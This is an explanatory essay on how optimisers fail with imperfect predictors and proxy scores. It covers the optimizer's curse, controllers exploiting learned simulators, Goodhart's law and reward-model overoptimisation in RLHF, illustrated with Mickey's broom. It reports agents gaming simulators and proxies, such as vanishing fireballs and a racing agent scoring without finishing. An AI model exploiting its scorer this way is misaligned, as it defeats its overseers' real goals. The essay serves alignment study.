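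A generator that starts out imitating sensible human behaviour may stop doing so as it learns, which also weakens the protection it gives. The cross-entropy method moves its generator towards whatever scored well in the previous round. MuZero's developers train the policy network to imitate the results of the search, so over time it proposes more of the actions that score highly.

A hard limit is more reliable, but limiting each action or plan doesn't limit the total effect. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* searches only movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in its training data, but twenty of these in a row can still cover 2.6 metres. Similarly, Mickey could restrict the generator to two proposals, pouring one load and doing nothing. The broom pours a load, checks the cauldron and plans again. It is now 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and one more load would make it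 99.5% sure, so it pours another. The workshop still floods, even though no plan the broom considers contains more than one load.

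## What goes wrong when the predictor is inaccurate?

Suppose Mickey has written a scoring function that covers everything he cares about, and only the broom's predictor is flawed. The predictor overestimates some plans and underestimates others, but its estimates are right on average. The broom will still be too optimistic, on average, about the plans it carries out, because a plan is more likely to get the highest predicted score if the predictor has overestimated it.

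### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were thinking of executives who choose among investments based on an analysis that might cost $50,000, when working out the true values might cost millions.

The proof takes one line. Let μ stand for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate k and the option that is really best m. Then

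$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m$$

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the next because m has the highest true value. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, m, so it averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the search overestimates its own choice. It is at least as large as the right-hand side, so it then averages zero or more, and exactly zero only if the search never picks a wrong option.

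The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate is then the largest error. Smith and Winkler put the average overestimate at 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten, in figures reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For 1,000 options it is 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from the same normal distribution.

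The worst case is when all the options have the same true value, because searching then gains nothing. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the search picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error. With the corrected figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the overestimate shrinks much more slowly as the true values move apart than the 2006 paper suggested.

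Errors that all the estimates share do less damage than independent errors. For example, the estimates for several ways of developing one oil field all depend on how much oil is in the ground. If that guess is too high, every estimate rises and the ranking may not change. If two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independent errors make the chosen option's estimate half a point too high on average. When both estimates always have the same error, the chosen option's estimate is correct on average.

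In most real problems the options also differ in true value, and then search does help. Suppose the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, like the errors. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the best of 1,000 estimates averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the winning estimate, or 2.29, is true value. That is far better than the average of 0 from a random choice, but only half of what the broom predicted. The table shows how this result changes with the predictor's accuracy.

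| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's estimate (best of 1,000) | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

As the predictor gets less accurate, the predicted score of the chosen option rises and its true value falls. The true value still stays above zero in every row, and it would rise slowly if the broom checked more options. If prediction errors had no other effect, checking more options would never do harm.

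This reassuring result depends on all the estimates being equally noisy. Suppose the broom chooses among ten familiar plans, whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and whose estimates are almost exact. The best of them is worth 1.54 on average. Now a faster computer lets the broom also consider 1,000 unfamiliar plans. Their true values have a mean of −2 and the same standard deviation, but the predictor's errors about them have a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking unfamiliar plan has an average estimate of 8.25, so the broom nearly always picks it. Its true value averages about −1, so the larger search leaves Mickey about 2.5 points worse off on average.

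### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a belief about how the true values vary before anyone has analysed a particular option. When everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

where m and s are now the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in estimate i. The correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisier ones harder. With s and σ both equal to 1, it halves 4.58 to 2.29, which is the right answer.

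If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction doesn't change the ranking. The broom carries out the same plan but expects a lower score from it. The correction affects the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others are each labelled with the number of coins inside plus one roll of a twenty-sided die minus another, and the highest of these labels is 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurate box holds. The broom's estimate for its unfamiliar plan is also noisier than the rest. The correction cuts that estimate from 8.25 to about −1, and the broom goes back to a familiar plan.

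*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by the corrected estimates gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing by the raw ones. But this proof and the proof that the overestimate disappears both assume that the prior matches the actual distribution of true values. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but the broom's designers, wanting to keep an open mind, set s to 3. The formula then multiplies estimates by 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the winner of 1,000 gets a corrected estimate of 4.13 but is worth only 2.29. Priors that express ignorance are usually too wide in this way, so the correction usually removes only part of the curse.

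Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is to learn the prior from the estimates themselves, since the results of many similar decisions show how widely true values tend to vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for experiments, with a model that can pull each one's estimate towards the mean by a different amount. This approach suits a company that has run hundreds of similar experiments, but not a broom considering a plan unlike any it has tried, because its records don't show how wrong the predictor is about such plans. If the broom guesses the noise σᵢ for each plan, some guesses will be too low. The search then favours the plans whose noise it has underestimated, so errors in the noise estimates bring back the winner's curse.

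Ben-Haim's own proposal doesn't use a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum value for the result and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. When choosing a single option, this means maximising (Vᵢ − q)/sᵢ, where q is the required value and sᵢ is a rough scale for the error. Suppose Mickey requires a score of 0.9. Topping up has an estimate of 0.99 and an error scale of 0.01, giving 9. Pouring without stopping has an estimate of 0.999 but an error scale of 0.05, giving about 2, so the broom tops up. This is satisficing with a safety margin, and someone must still supply the error scales.

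Another remedy is to make two independent estimates of every option, using one to choose an option and the other to report the chosen option's value. The reported value is unbiased because the errors in the second set of estimates did not affect the choice. The choice does not improve, and may get worse, because it uses only half the evidence. Machine learning researchers do this when they hold out part of their data to test the model they selected.

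Q-learning estimates the total reward to expect from each action. Each update adds the reward just received to the highest estimate among the next actions. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update carries the error into the estimate for the previous action. To reduce this error, Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the next action and the other to value it.

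### Searching beyond the training data

If every estimate is within ε of the true value, argmax picks an option at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many options the search checks. The chosen option's true value is at least its estimate minus ε. Its estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which is at least the best option's true value minus ε. This guarantee only holds if ε is the *largest* error among all the options the search might pick. Training reduces a predictor's *average* error on the examples in its data, and that average can be tiny even when the largest error elsewhere is enormous.

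A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, called *World Models* like the later survey, shows what can happen. They trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game *Doom* without letting it practise in the game. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks formed a learned simulator of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller, with only 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible inside the simulator. (Learned simulators can also run faster than many of the environments they copy, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in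 retelling the case.)

In early runs, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the predictor's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

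They defended against this by making the simulator more random. The predictor gives a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the simulator's draws from it vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
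| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had an almost perfect simulated score but did no better in the real game than random moves. According to the paper, the simulator had so little randomness that it never sampled an outcome in which a fireball appears, whatever the controller did, so the controller could not learn to dodge. People often cite these scores as a case of an agent exploiting its simulator, but the vanishing fireballs in the early runs are better evidence that search exploits a predictor's mistakes.

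At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify that temperature only by testing in the real game. The simulated scores in the table fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing the controller with the highest simulated score would have meant choosing the one that did worst in the real game. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less, though its real scores also varied less.

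Engineers face a similar problem when they search for new designs. They train a network to predict a design's score from a fixed set of past designs, such as protein sequences or superconducting materials, whose scores have been measured. They then run gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes the small change to a design that raises its predicted score fastest. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain why this often produces poor or invalid designs. When designs have many dimensions, the valid ones may occupy only a small part of the space of possible designs. All the training data come from that part, so the network is not trained to give low scores to designs outside it. Where the network overestimates those designs, gradient ascent moves towards them.

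This is a prediction error, because the network predicts a quantity that engineers could measure if they built the design. When the measured quantity is itself a poor proxy for what people want, the same selection effect is usually called Goodhart's law.

### Accurate predictions and wrong comparisons

A predictor can be accurate about everything in its data and still rank actions badly. An extreme case arises in models that predict features instead of images. If the network that produces the features turns every picture into the same list of numbers, the next list is perfectly predictable and the training error is zero. The predictions are then useless for choosing an action, because the predicted outcome is the same for every action. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prediction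 error alone, with nothing to prevent this collapse. In four simulated tasks, the model performed about as well as choosing actions at random.

Developers therefore add a second training term that keeps the features varied. Wang and colleagues tested whether the resulting models compare actions correctly. They took a recorded moment, the action that followed and the situation it led to. They kept the start and end fixed and searched for a slightly different action that the model predicted would lead even closer to the recorded end. They found such actions in all four tasks. They then carried out 1,000 of them for each model, task and step size, from the same starting points in the simulator. On average, the results were further from the recorded end than the original action's result.

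Some of these false improvements were bound to happen. The recorded action reproduces the recorded end exactly, so no alternative could do better in reality. But unless the model's prediction for that action is already perfect, some tiny change to the action will usually improve the predicted result. Wang and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for the smallest changes. More tellingly, for several combinations of model and task, many of the false improvements persisted when they made the change five times as large.

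To fix this, Wang and colleagues search for such an action at each training step and penalise the model if, on average over a batch, the alternatives look better than the real actions. This raised the planning success of both models they tested in every task. In a strict version of a task where the agent must go through a doorway into another room, success rose from 82% to 95.8% for one model and from 73.8% to 79.4% for the other. Most other gains were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single trained model on 100 test problems, and they tuned the new method's settings for each task, so the smaller gains could be partly luck.

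Better comparisons matter more as the search gets larger, because extra candidates can't make up for a bad predictor. Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound for their robot planner that shows this. The bound includes terms for the number of candidates and the reach of the first proposal, plus the errors of three learned parts: the world model, the language model's corrections and its final ranking. These three errors don't shrink as the number of candidates grows, so once they dominate, adding candidates stops improving the bound. The bound covers a single planning step, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to separate the sources of error, not as a guarantee of performance.

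Extra candidates do help when the predictor is perfect. Zhang and colleagues let a rival planner use the simulator, and it gained 10 to 12 percentage points on each set of tasks when they doubled its candidates from 8 to 16.

### Errors that build up over steps

To evaluate a long plan, a system usually predicts one step, feeds the prediction back in as the new starting point, and predicts the next. Each step adds an error of its own and also passes on the errors of the steps before. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and an error in the starting point grows by at most a factor L in one step, the error after H steps is at most

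$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

Suppose the broom's predictor is off by a millimetre per step and the plan has 20 steps. If errors stay the same size from step to step (L = 1), the total error is at most 20 mm. If each step increases earlier errors by a fifth, the total is at most 187 mm, and if each step reduces them by a fifth, it stays below 5 mm. The physics of the task therefore matters as much as the quality of the predictor. For example, small differences shrink as water settles in a cauldron but grow when a broom is balanced on its end.

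The formula treats ε, the error per step, as fixed, but it often grows. After a few steps the predictor is working from its own slightly wrong outputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Training the predictor on its own outputs reduces this problem. In experiments by Zholus and colleagues, training of this kind, ten steps ahead, enabled the robot arm to get around the kitchen appliance.

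Longer plans also create more opportunities for the optimizer's curse, because there are more possible plans and each has more points where the predictor might err in its favour. A 20-step plan can get the highest score because the predictor is badly wrong about a single moment in it, such as when a fireball disappears.

### Making the estimates pessimistic

To guard against overestimates, designers can try to lower the least reliable estimates. One method is to train an ensemble, a group of predictors that start from different random parameters or learn from different samples of the data. Their estimates tend to be close on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them all, and to differ on unfamiliar ones. The planner then scores each plan by the average estimate minus a penalty for how much the estimates differ, or by the lowest estimate.

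An ensemble detects only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose five predictors each have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.71. The shared part of the error produces no disagreement, so the penalty misses it. Members that learned from the same records may well share their worst mistakes. For instance, if none of the recorded games showed what happens when the player stands in a certain corner, all five predictors might wrongly treat the corner as safe.

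Other methods use one predictor that also estimates its own uncertainty. Ha and Schmidhuber discuss PILCO, an earlier system that learned a Bayesian model of its environment, and conclude that such uncertainty estimates help but do not fully solve the problem. An uncertainty estimate is also a prediction, and the search can find actions for which it is too low.

Trabucco and colleagues build the pessimism into training. Their method runs gradient ascent on the half-trained network to find the designs that a search would pick, and then trains the network to give those designs lower scores. The network f̂ minimises

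$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat{f}(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}\big[\hat{f}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat{f}(x)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on past designs x with measured scores y. The second lowers the predicted scores of designs that the search finds and raises those of designs in the data, so that the network doesn't predict low scores for every design. Under certain assumptions, the trained network never overestimates the scores of designs close to the data. The method did best on four of seven test problems, which included proteins, robot bodies and superconductors, and overall it scored 1.16 times as high as the best earlier method.

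The number α sets the strength of the pessimism. If it is too small, the search still finds designs that the network overrates, and if it is too large, the network rates every new design below the old ones, so the search stays with designs already in the data. Finding the right value by trial would require building and measuring designs, which the method is meant to avoid. Trabucco and colleagues instead limit how far the average score of the search's designs may exceed that of the data, using one limit for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones.

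The protection is also designed for a search of a particular strength. The final search takes 50 steps, as the searches in training did, to keep it where the network has been trained to make pessimistic predictions. In the paper's tests, changing the number of steps had little effect on the results. But the method has no safeguard against a different kind of search, or one strong enough to go well beyond the region explored in training.

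All these methods give up good options along with bad ones. Before one of their real-robot tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the world model on ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket. The model then predicted successful placements accurately, although none were in its training data. A planner with a heavy penalty for unfamiliar outcomes might have rejected all of those placements.

### Replanning and new data

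A system can also keep the same predictor and replan more often, so that errors build up over only a few steps. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* replanned after every movement.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. With a simulated two-jointed arm, one of their models succeeded in 36.6% of trials when it planned 25 movements and carried them all out without looking again, and in 67% when it could look once after 25 movements and make a second plan. In the strict doorway task, the figures were 37% and 73.8%. The comparison overstates the benefit of replanning, because the second plan also gave the system twice as many movements.

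Replanning corrects errors that differ from one step to the next, or that still leave the system closer to its goal. It doesn't correct an error that prevents progress and recurs every time. If a robot arm's predictor ignores an obstacle, the arm will push against it, observe that it hasn't moved, and make the same plan again. The system has to learn from what happened to stop repeating the error.

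The most direct remedy is to learn from real outcomes. For harder problems, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend running the trained agent in the real environment, recording what happens, retraining the predictor and repeating the process. This works especially well against exploitation, because the search leads the system to the predictor's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with models trained on only 5% of the usual data. They carried out actions that the model wrongly favoured and added the true results to the training data. This improved planning more than adding the same number of random variations of the same size. They reset the simulator to a recorded moment each time, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

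Soares argues that a system has reason to correct a faulty predictor, but this depends on where the system's score comes from. A controller trained only inside a learned simulator gets its score from that simulator. If the simulator mistakenly makes fireballs vanish, this counts as a success, and the controller has no reason to correct the mistake. The mistake lowers its score only when it plays the real game.

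Some mistakes also do serious harm before the predictor can learn from them. If the broom's predictor wrongly rates it safe to drag the full cauldron closer to the well, one attempt will tip the water over the floor. The attempt will provide excellent training data, but replanning afterwards can't prevent the spill.

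## What goes wrong when the scoring function is incomplete or scores the wrong thing?

A broom with a perfect predictor can still flood the workshop, because Mickey's scoring function gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else. In the talk MIRI published, Soares compares this function with a longer list of what Mickey cares about, in which a flooded workshop subtracts 10 points, a funny result adds 0.2, a death subtracts a million, and there is "a whole lot more". The table adds only the flood from this list to the four earlier actions, again with made-up probabilities.

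| Action | Broom's expected score | Probability of a flood | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pour one measured load | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Pour one load, check, and top up | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 |
| Pour without stopping | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.999 − 9 = −8.001 |

The broom's highest-scoring action, pouring without stopping, is the worst one for Mickey. The exact penalty for a flood hardly matters, because pouring without stopping is worse for Mickey than doing nothing as long as a flood lowers his score by more than about 1.11 points.

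For the first three actions, the two columns of scores nearly agree. A broom that could choose only among those would top up the cauldron, and Mickey would lose just 0.01 compared with his best option. If he had tested the scoring function on only those actions, he would have thought it was good. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help him either. The floor would have stayed dry if the broom had wrongly predicted that endless pouring would crack the cauldron.

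If Mickey added a penalty for flooding to the scoring function, the broom would pour one load and stop. But the other terms would still be missing, and some of the rarest events matter most. If a death subtracts a million points, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone cancels the value of a full cauldron. Mickey would have to think of every such risk before the broom started.

### Variables left out of the objective

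Stuart Russell, in a passage quoted in MIRI's transcript, says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. The broom's objective gives no value to a dry floor, so the broom will accept any amount of water there to gain 0.009 in the probability of a full cauldron. Omitted variables are not always at risk, though. The colour of Mickey's hat is also missing from the objective, but the hat is safe as long as nothing the broom could do to it would help fill the cauldron.

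People probably can't write a complete objective for an AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing contracts, which routinely fail to cover everything that might happen. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill them later. The paper concludes that AI researchers should assume a system's objective will always differ from what people want, and design for that.

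In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's point into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's true score U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy score, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

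If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest value. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The table shows one possible path, with a made-up starting point and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

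| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the true score rises and then falls. If the designers checked the site only during the first half, they would conclude that the proxy works.

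The damage is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The main theorem is that, without such a floor, the robot will eventually push the true score below any given level, however low, provided that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or scores below that level. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. Each further unit of resources spent on an attribute must add less to the true score than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

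The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about resources. Because every attribute competes with every other, the robot can always raise its proxy score by sacrificing the attributes it ignores. Mickey's hat doesn't compete with the water in the cauldron, so the theorem doesn't apply to the hat. But much of what people value does depend on shared supplies of land, energy, money and time. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising until its proxy score is as high as possible, and a system that stops early might stop near the middle row of the table.

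Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. The first is for the robot to hold every ignored attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy score is a real gain, but nobody knows how to specify this for a long and mostly unknown list of attributes. The second is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where extra resources currently add most to the true score. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can react. If the robot may waste resources, it could give up a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only plan that avoids a loss in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

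### How much the designers would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a scoring function needs before it is safe to maximise. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the value of acting at random and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary scoring function. Acting at random is useless but mostly harmless. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there.

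In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe, with a true score of 1, or unsafe, with a score of 0. A fraction p of outcomes are safe. The agent can bring about any given outcome with probability q, but the designers don't know in advance which ones will be possible. For the agent to achieve an average true score of at least v, which is larger than p, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true scores:

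$$\frac{1}{q}\left[\,v \log_2 \frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. It is multiplied by 1/q because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the designers have to identify about 1/q of them.

If v is 0.5 and both p and q are one in a million, the formula gives about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figure is too large to be practical, because describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the brackets measure how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description doesn't by itself make an outcome rare. For the brackets to reach one terabyte with v at 0.5, safe outcomes would have to make up about one in 2 to the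 power of 16 trillion.

Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible strings of future data, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. The theorem requires the designers to supply every bit of information needed to pick out these rare outcomes because it treats the scores of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one flood is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version allows for groups of outcomes with identical scores, but still treats the groups as independent. People learn to avoid floods in general after seeing very few of them. The theorem therefore shows what maximisation does with a scoring function that generalises badly, but not how well a learned scoring function would generalise.

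Marklund and colleagues also prove that weakly optimising even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than acting at random. This holds under a mild condition, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its original behaviour.

### Wrong predictions and wrong scores

Soares thinks errors in the scoring function are worse than errors in the predictor. This view rests on two claims: that a system has a reason to correct its predictions but not its scoring function, and that false beliefs limit the damage it can do. Comparing two brooms helps to test both claims.

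The first broom uses Mickey's scores, including the −10 for a flood, but its predictor wrongly gives floods a probability of zero. The second predicts floods correctly, but its scoring function ignores them. Since the formula multiplies probabilities by scores, a probability of zero has the same effect as a score of zero. Both brooms calculate 0.999 for endless pouring and choose it, and Mickey loses about 8 points. The first broom's false belief about floods didn't limit the damage, because it didn't make the broom any worse at pouring.

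The two brooms behave differently after the flood. The first sees water on the floor, which it had ruled out. If its predictor can learn, it will predict floods in future and pour only one load. The second had already predicted a flood with 90% probability, so it has nothing to learn from the wet floor and will do the same again.

A theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 makes this difference precise. A system that maximises its expected score never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, e, before it acts:

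$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a, e\,]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

The same scoring function, U, appears on both sides. Evidence about the world can therefore be worth having, but evidence that Mickey would have preferred a different scoring function has no value under U unless it also helps the system predict something that U counts.

A system corrects a false prediction only if it sees the relevant evidence. If the system wrongly predicts that topping up the cauldron will shatter it, the broom will never top it up, so the system will never get the evidence that would correct the prediction.

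Conversely, a system that treats its scores as something to predict can have a reason to correct them. Suppose the broom thinks it equally likely that a flood costs Mickey 0 points or 10. Without asking him, its best action is topping up, with an expected score of 0.965. If it asks first, it can pour without stopping when floods don't matter (0.999) and pour one load when they do (0.95), which averages 0.9745. Asking therefore raises its expected score by almost 0.01 points. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea as a game in which the robot tries to maximise the person's score without knowing what it is.

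This doesn't fully remove the asymmetry, because the broom still needs a fixed rule for interpreting what Mickey says and does. If the rule treats a scream as approval, the broom will learn the wrong scores, though they will be correct by its own standard. It also can't learn that floods matter if it started by giving that possibility zero probability. The asymmetry now applies to the rule instead of the scores, which is an improvement if the rule is easier to get right.

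Evidence about the scores also takes more human work to collect than evidence about the predictions. Whenever the floor gets wet, the broom can check its prediction against the result, but someone has to judge how bad a wet floor is.

### Goodhart's law and learned scores

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes this version. One of its examples is an AI system that learned to play a racing video game and achieved a high score without ever completing the course.

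*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of this. When a measure is noisy, the option that scores highest tends to be overrated even if nothing else is wrong, which is called the optimizer's curse. A measure may track the goal only within the usual range, as the cauldron's fullness does for ordinary amounts of pouring. It may correlate with the goal without causing it, so that lifting the float in the cauldron raises the reading without adding water. Someone with other goals may also manipulate the measure.

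Developers of language models often learn their scoring function from people's judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and a network called a reward model learns to assign each answer a score, r. The training treats the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The developers then select answers with high scores, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is a proxy, and it contains errors because it learned from a limited number of comparisons.

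In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how stronger selection by a proxy score affects the true score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

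They fitted two formulas to the gain in true score, using d for the square root of the KL divergence (in nats) between the optimised system and the original. The gain was d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 1,400, and choosing from more answers than that lowers the true score.

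Larger proxies made β smaller and so delayed the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

Independent, normally distributed errors don't explain the decline, because stronger selection would still raise the true score, as with the broom's noisy predictions. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same holds for any independent error with light tails, provided that the true score has no upper limit. An error has heavy tails if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function decays.

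When errors in the proxy score are heavy-tailed, a small change in the system's behaviour can greatly raise its average proxy score while barely changing its true score. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so that an error of more than a million has a probability of 10^−18. If the system is trained to produce an answer with such an error once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before, its average proxy score rises by at least 100 points. The KL divergence from the original system is about 10^−4 × ln(10^−4/10^−18), or 0.003. If proxy scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence this small could raise their average by at most 0.08.

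Developers commonly penalise a system's KL divergence from its original version to stop it from exploiting a flawed reward model. This penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the system can then get an enormous score from the reward model while staying almost identical to the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text that this reward model would overrate. To produce the best of these strings 1% of the time, a language model would have needed a KL divergence of more than 13, and its average score would have risen by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and the reward models were small,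 but heavy tails don't seem to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

Kwa and colleagues think the size of the error probably depends on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about answers more than one point from average, but its error for the rest has a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only answers with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true score of 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because the highest proxy scores belong mostly to mediocre answers that the proxy happened to overrate. The error in this example has light tails and averages zero for answers of every quality.

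More data should reduce the errors, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how quickly. The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and the experiment recorded the highest true score each proxy reached.

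This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between models and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the two larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm had a small but statistically significant advantage when the labels contained no noise. When the labels were noisy, with about a third of the comparisons differing from the true ranking, the fits were somewhat looser, explaining around 95% or 96% of the variation.

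This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If the same curve continued, another increase of that size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons.

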